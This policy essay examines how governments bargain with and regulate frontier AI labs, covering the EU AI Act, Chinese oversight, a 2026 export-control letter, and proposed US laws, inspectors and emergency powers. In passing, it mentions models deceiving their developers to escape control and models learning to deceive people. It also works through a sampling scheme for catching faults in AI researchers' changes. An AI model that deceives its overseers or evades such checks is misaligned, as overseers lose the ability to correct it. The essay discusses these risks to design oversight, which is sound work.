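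The main conflict is over switching costs, what a customer would have to spend to change suppliers. High switching costs let a developer charge more, but they also make the buyer less sovereign. If leaving would cost a country $50 million a year, the developer can charge almost $50 million a year more than an equally good rival before the country has a reason to leave. Leicht thinks data centres create the most durable switching costs, because a country that has bought one is largely stuck with it, and the chips inside may run one developer's models better than others.

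Bargaining power therefore depends heavily on who pays for the data centre. The developer can press for better terms later if the country pays, but if the developer pays, the host gains bargaining power once the chips are installed, as with the mines Vernon described.

Leicht also suggests that a lab on bad terms with Washington might seem more trustworthy to countries wary of American influence. But in June, Anthropic's quarrel with the administration didn't protect its foreign customers, and may have made the order more likely. A local data centre wouldn't have helped them either, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

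Leicht advises importing countries to work out what they need before they negotiate, and to form buying groups. Many governments don't yet know what they would do with a data centre, so developers can easily sell them one they will hardly use. A group of countries with a clear list of requirements would be a more attractive customer and a tougher one. Stanford FSI is less hopeful about a larger version, in which middle powers would pool their purchases to support an alternative to American and Chinese technology. It expects them to struggle to act together, and Washington to try to draw individual countries away with separate deals.

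### A law and an optional code in Europe

The European Union can regulate the models a company sells there without the company's agreement. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

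The EU's AI Act leaves many details open, so independent experts wrote a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they are following the law, while the others have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

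The safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signers must write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models. They must also report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm, and ranges from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Paris Call is much vaguer about incidents.

Meta lost some convenience by refusing, but the Act still applies to it. A lab that turned down a testing agreement with CAISI, by contrast, would have no federal duty to let anyone test its models. The European system therefore gives companies some choice about how to comply but doesn't depend on their consent.

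Even so, the EU had to negotiate for access to Mythos. The Act sets conditions for selling a model in Europe but doesn't require a company to offer one, and Anthropic was giving Mythos only to chosen partners. The EU's cyber defenders wanted the model because it was dangerous in the wrong hands, but the EU couldn't use fines to get it. In July, a Commission spokesperson told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" and said in the same briefing that the EU hoped to step up its talks with Anthropic. These positions are consistent, because the EU can negotiate for access without negotiating over its rules.

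However, Chatham House notes that the EU has weakened and delayed parts of the Act because member states worried about holding back European companies. It also sees Europe moving towards the view that controlling infrastructure brings more power than setting rules, a view the June order probably strengthened.

### How China reaches into its companies

Only the United States and China have several leading labs, and the Chinese government has less need for formal deals with its own. Companies must register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment before offering services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to test a model's answers to at least 2,000 questions and check separately that it refuses forbidden ones.

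Most large technology companies in China have a Communist Party organization, because party rules call for one in any workplace with three or more party members. The state also buys small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. The stake gives officials regular information about the business and a say in it, much as the golden share gives the American president a say in U.S. Steel.

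Companies still influence the rules. The draft rules for generative AI that China's Cyberspace Administration published in April 2023 required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and researchers commented, the final version required developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted systems that a company doesn't offer to the public. Officials have reason to listen, because the state needs these companies to compete with American ones.

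The Chinese government needs less explicit bargaining partly because a Chinese company that rejects an official request has little hope of winning in court. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to sue the Pentagon and won in one of two courts. If the American government copied China's use of board seats and party channels without courts to restrain it, companies and their customers would lose much of their protection from officials' mistakes.

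These channels also don't guarantee that Chinese officials know what matters most about frontier models. The security assessment focuses on the content a service provides to the public, and the exemption for private systems leaves out the stage when a lab first discovers that its model can break into computers. A party secretary at the company might hear about this early, but would need engineers to explain how serious it was.

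## Could general law do the job instead?

Many critics of governing AI companies through negotiated deals want the government to have more power over those companies. But they want that power to come from a law that states in advance what officials can demand, applies to every company in the same position, and lets a court check whether officials have followed it. Lawyers call these requirements the rule of law.

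### What the critics object to

Officials who make separate deals with each lab can treat two similar labs differently without explaining why, and if the terms are secret, the labs may never find out. At a July 2026 hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies (S&P Global, 2026).

Officials with this much discretion can also punish a company for criticizing them, as a California judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). But the appeals court in Washington saw no retaliation in Anthropic's other case. Until the courts settle the question, executives at every lab have a reason to be careful about what they say in public.

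Deals also tend to suit large companies. OpenAI could afford to keep technical experts in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but a start-up probably couldn't. Private meetings between officials and companies make regulatory capture (when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees) more likely, because customers and smaller rivals aren't there to object.

General law has some of the same faults, because companies lobby over bills too. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft was weaker than one of the main bills in Congress, and Hashim thinks it might even have made stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. But once the draft leaked, safety advocates could read and attack it. Any bill has to become public before Congress votes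 on it, while the White House can keep its framework for reviewing models private for as long as it likes.

The objection about courts is the hardest to answer. An informal request gives a judge no decision to review, and a company that settles gives up its chance of a ruling. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that a dispute can end without a ruling even when officials issue a formal order.

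### Was the June letter lawful?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for something the published rules don't otherwise restrict. According to Mayer Brown, the department's letter to Anthropic claimed authority under the rule on foreign military intelligence services and under a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

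The law firm considers the letter novel in several ways. The department had previously written a rule on exporting model weights, but had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item. The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although a user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not weights or code. Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access. That suggests some legislators thought it lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency already has.

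Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but it questions whether these particular laws allowed the department to restrict every foreigner in the world.

Few officials had to agree before the letter went out. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter didn't go through this review and that the law didn't require it to. According to S&P Global, he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk. He also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the procedure in the president's June order. That procedure is officially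 voluntary, but Kessler was describing a penalty for ignoring it.

Anthropic didn't sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion had few other arguments because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies.

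A week later the department lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge has ruled on that question, so the department could still send a similar letter.

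Officials could have used export controls more openly. Mayer Brown points out that the department has a holding category for newly controlled technology. Once officials knew which abilities worried them, they could have used it to publish a control that applied to every developer.

### Is Congress too slow?

Cowen and others who defend informal bargaining reply that general law arrives too late or not at all, and they can point to plenty of evidence from Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. One of the most important, the FRONTIER Act, went from discussion draft to formal bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject, but it still isn't law more than four months after its introduction.

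Speed is a good argument for giving officials emergency powers, and Congress can grant those powers by statute. Officials then don't have to wait for a new law in each emergency. Bank regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank two days after it announced its losses, using powers that Congress had given them long before.

Congress's failure to legislate is a better defence, because officials who face a dangerous model this month can't wait for a bill. That justifies making deals but not keeping their terms secret, since the White House could publish its review framework without Congress. Deals also bind only the companies that agree to them. Several labs have offered to admit independent monitors, but Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can make every company do so.

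### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a general law on frontier AI should cover the large companies that develop the technology, regardless of which models they build or how customers use them. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Ball wrote the paper before joining the Trump White House as an adviser and has since moved to OpenAI.

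Most existing laws cover models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. In 2024, California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasoned at length before answering. The bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming.

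It is also unclear which computation counts toward the threshold. A lab may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run from the middle, or let a model keep learning after release. Lawyers could argue about each of these, and a lab would have a reason to choose the method that kept its model just under the threshold. Outsiders already have trouble applying the threshold. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, none from Anthropic or Google, probably because labs rarely publish how much computation they use in training.

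A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities, but then a lab could avoid regulation by not looking for them. Some dangers also don't come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the lab's security, or managers might quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such theft and sabotage.

Regulating how AI is used has different problems. A bank that uses a model to assess loans can't tell whether the model learned during training to deceive people. Rules about use also affect far more people. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans from companies whose AI systems helped make decisions about jobs, loans or health care. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered an employer who advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

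They would therefore apply the law to a company once its spending passes a threshold, for example $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect legislators to find it easier to follow which companies are at the frontier than how models work. A threshold this high would also spare start-ups, which partly answers the complaint that regulation protects incumbents.

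Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse particular duties, partly because they may disagree about them. At a minimum, a company would have to disclose its riskiest activities. It might also have to adopt a plan for managing risk, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in outside auditors for major decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspection.

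Disclosure rules best show why it matters whether a law regulates companies or models. Labs change their models all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new". Under entity-based regulation, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports. Officials would then learn about a powerful model even if the company never released it.

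One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers such a split would be easy to spot.

Laws that cover only the biggest companies have more trouble with developers who spend less. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and his warning applies at least as well to these laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous models behind the frontier. The problem is urgent because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and an American law would be hard to enforce against the Chinese companies that build many of them.

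Ball's move to OpenAI is a reason to check whether the proposal favours large labs. It doesn't obviously favour them, because OpenAI would have the new duties and its smaller competitors wouldn't. The proposal also leaves open how demanding those duties should be, which matters more to a large lab than what triggers them.

### A blueprint with a 72-hour limit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a much more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. It would cover companies that have trained or started training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would regularly review the operations threshold because ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do.

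Each company would write and publish a safety framework that met minimum government standards and covered five dangers: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Regulators could raise the standards, or change technical requirements as safety research improved, but no change could reduce the public's margin of safety. This would stop companies from quietly weakening their commitments, as many have done with their voluntary frameworks.

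Federal testers would evaluate the models, and a separate team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks, would examine how the company works. They would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The auditors under the White House Accord check only compliance with the framework. ARI would eventually let private inspectors help check compliance, but would always leave it to the government to judge whether the framework is good enough.

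Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research, including how much computing power AI uses when working by itself and what share of the results people check. They would report any major change within four business days. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that listed companies file for investors. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a quarterly report would cover about six months of progress at the old rate, so the rule on major changes may matter more than the quarterly reports.

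In an emergency, a few senior officials could order a company to stop developing, using or selling a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case quickly, but only for a fixed period. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or about to happen to keep the order in place.

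If these rules had applied in June, the Commerce Department would have had until Monday to go to court after sending its letter on Friday. Anthropic could have presented its evidence that weaker models found the same software flaws, and the government would have had to explain why Fable 5 was still an imminent danger. But ARI doesn't specify how long an order could last while the court decides. If the limit were 30 days, Anthropic might have been offline for longer than the 19 days it took to settle. Judges may also defer to officials on national security, as the Washington appeals court did over the Pentagon's designation.

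ARI also wants a company to halt further development or release when it and officials disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, until they resolve the disagreement. That is sensible if the model is dangerous. But the company would lose money every day while the officials lost nothing, so an official with a weak case could win by delaying.

### State laws and federal bills

California, New York and Illinois ask for much less than ARI does. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, as CSIS describes. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and Illinois and 72 hours in New York, but all three states require a report within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Only Illinois requires outside audits. California and New York dropped similar requirements before their bills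 became law, and New York also dropped whistleblower protections. None of the three states requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which SB 1047 would have required.

These changes followed pressure from industry, so companies negotiate over general laws too. The difference is that they all get the same result, and outsiders can compare successive drafts to see who gained.

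At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, started with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state definitions, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, so officials might have heard about near misses. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which would be among the most useful to know about. The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, while the states cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. A month-long violation could therefore have led to a $30 million fine, which is still small for the largest labs.

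The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override of state laws. In July, the sponsors turned the section on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act and limited its effect on state law to auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures (Policy Gradients). In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

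By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two competing bills had appeared, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

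| | What the government learns | What it can stop | Who can appeal | What is left to negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Safety frameworks and serious incidents, plus audits in Illinois | Nothing in advance, but it can seek fines | The company, in court | Little, since each company writes its own framework |
| FRONTIER (revised) | What independent inspectors find | Dangerous models | The company, through the ordinary courts | A lot, because there are no binding federal safety standards |
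| MONITOR | What independent inspectors find before release | Any covered model, until the government approves it | The company, through the ordinary courts | How much evidence is enough for approval |
| SAFE AI | What government evaluators find inside the company | Dangerous releases, and progress that is too fast | The company, through the ordinary courts | Limits on pace, and how much people oversee |
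| ARI's blueprint | Test results, examinations and quarterly reports on automation | Development, internal use or release | The company, in an expedited case | Safeguards above the federal minimum |

The answers on appeals for the three federal bills assume that Congress keeps the usual rules for challenging agencies. Under those rules, a customer like Legion might also be able to sue. If Congress instead copied the exemption in the export-control law, it would undo much of the advantage of having a statute.

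The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most information about models that a company uses only internally, because government staff would test these too. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. But most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If that happened in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Until the main duties began, officials and companies would have to keep making deals.

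### Private inspectors with a public licence

Ball had earlier proposed, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the government instead license private bodies to set and check standards. Companies that chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI, and a body that did its job badly could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a similar system in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licensed regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them.

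Private bodies are attractive because they can pay high salaries and change their methods without waiting for Congress. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy organization Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", but that a competitive market of verifiers will. Ball has been a fellow at Fathom. The Great American AI Act adopted part of this idea, with audits twice a year by licensed private organizations and some legal protection for the auditors.

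Companies might choose the most lenient inspector. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. To avoid this, ARI would have companies pay into a fund that the regulator controls, cap how much of an inspector's income can come from one company, and eventually have the government assign a second inspector for each type of danger. It would also remove inspectors' legal protection once the public depended on their work.

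But there may be too few labs for such a market. If no lab could provide more than 20% of an inspector's income and there were only five labs, an inspector with no other business would have to earn the same amount from each. A looser cap would let it depend more on a single lab. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests in its comments on OpenAI's proposal for federal law that, with about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

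### Building capacity first

Some people would put off detailed rules and spend the next few years building the government's ability to understand AI and act quickly, an approach known as radical optionality. Congress would pay for testers, secure computers and inspectors now, perhaps require companies to share information, and decide what to prohibit once it knew more. This suits a technology that could transform the world within ten years or have a much smaller effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly write that the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

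The approach also avoids locking a bad measure of safety into law. Its weakness is that officials might discover a dangerous model before Congress had given them the power to act. They would then have to ask the company for help or stretch an old law, as the Commerce Department did in June. Congress would therefore need to pass at least an emergency power along with the money, preferably one with a time limit and oversight by a judge.

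Every other option needs the same capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a requirement for CAISI to test models before release would have force only if CAISI had the staff to keep up. The government currently has different priorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices exports of chips and much else, has asked for its enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. Less than half of that increase would pay for everything CAISI reportedly needs in a year. The money would be useful at the bureau, but it would do little to help officials judge the next jailbreak.

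### Deals inside a statute

General law and company-specific deals can also work together. Each nuclear plant has its own licence, and CFIUS writes a separate agreement with each foreign investor whose promises it accepts, but in both cases Congress decided what officials may ask for.

Several of the AI proposals would do the same. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could require a company to "specify ... and adhere to" limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. The company would presumably propose a limit, officials would object or accept, and the result would bind that company alone. ARI would have each company write down when it will stop development or release, and hold the company to it.

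The same standard can require different terms for different labs. Suppose the law requires labs to check enough of the changes their AI researchers make to be 95% sure of catching a fault that affects one change in 300. That takes about 900 random checks, almost regardless of how many changes there are. A lab whose models make 90,000 changes a week could check 1% of them, while a lab with 9,000 would have to check nearly 10%. If the law required both labs to check 1%, the smaller one would make 90 checks and have only about a 26% chance of catching the fault. Officials need to know each lab to set the right percentage, but both labs can see that they are meeting the same standard.

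Someone still has to set the rate at one in 300 and decide what counts as a fault. Officials would also have to judge whether a test was realistic, whether a safeguard was good enough, how long a company should get to fix a problem, and when to declare an emergency. No statute could answer these questions for models that don't exist yet. But Congress could require officials to give written reasons, publish the terms except for real secrets, explain why one company's terms differ from another's, and review the terms on a fixed date. It could also let the company appeal to someone who hadn't taken part in the talks.

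A safety law wouldn't cover other bargaining between the government and labs. The Pentagon would still negotiate contracts, intelligence agencies would still choose which warnings to share, and labs would still want help with visas and electricity. Congress could at least forbid officials to bargain over safety decisions in these dealings, so that a lab couldn't get a lighter inspection by offering the military better terms.
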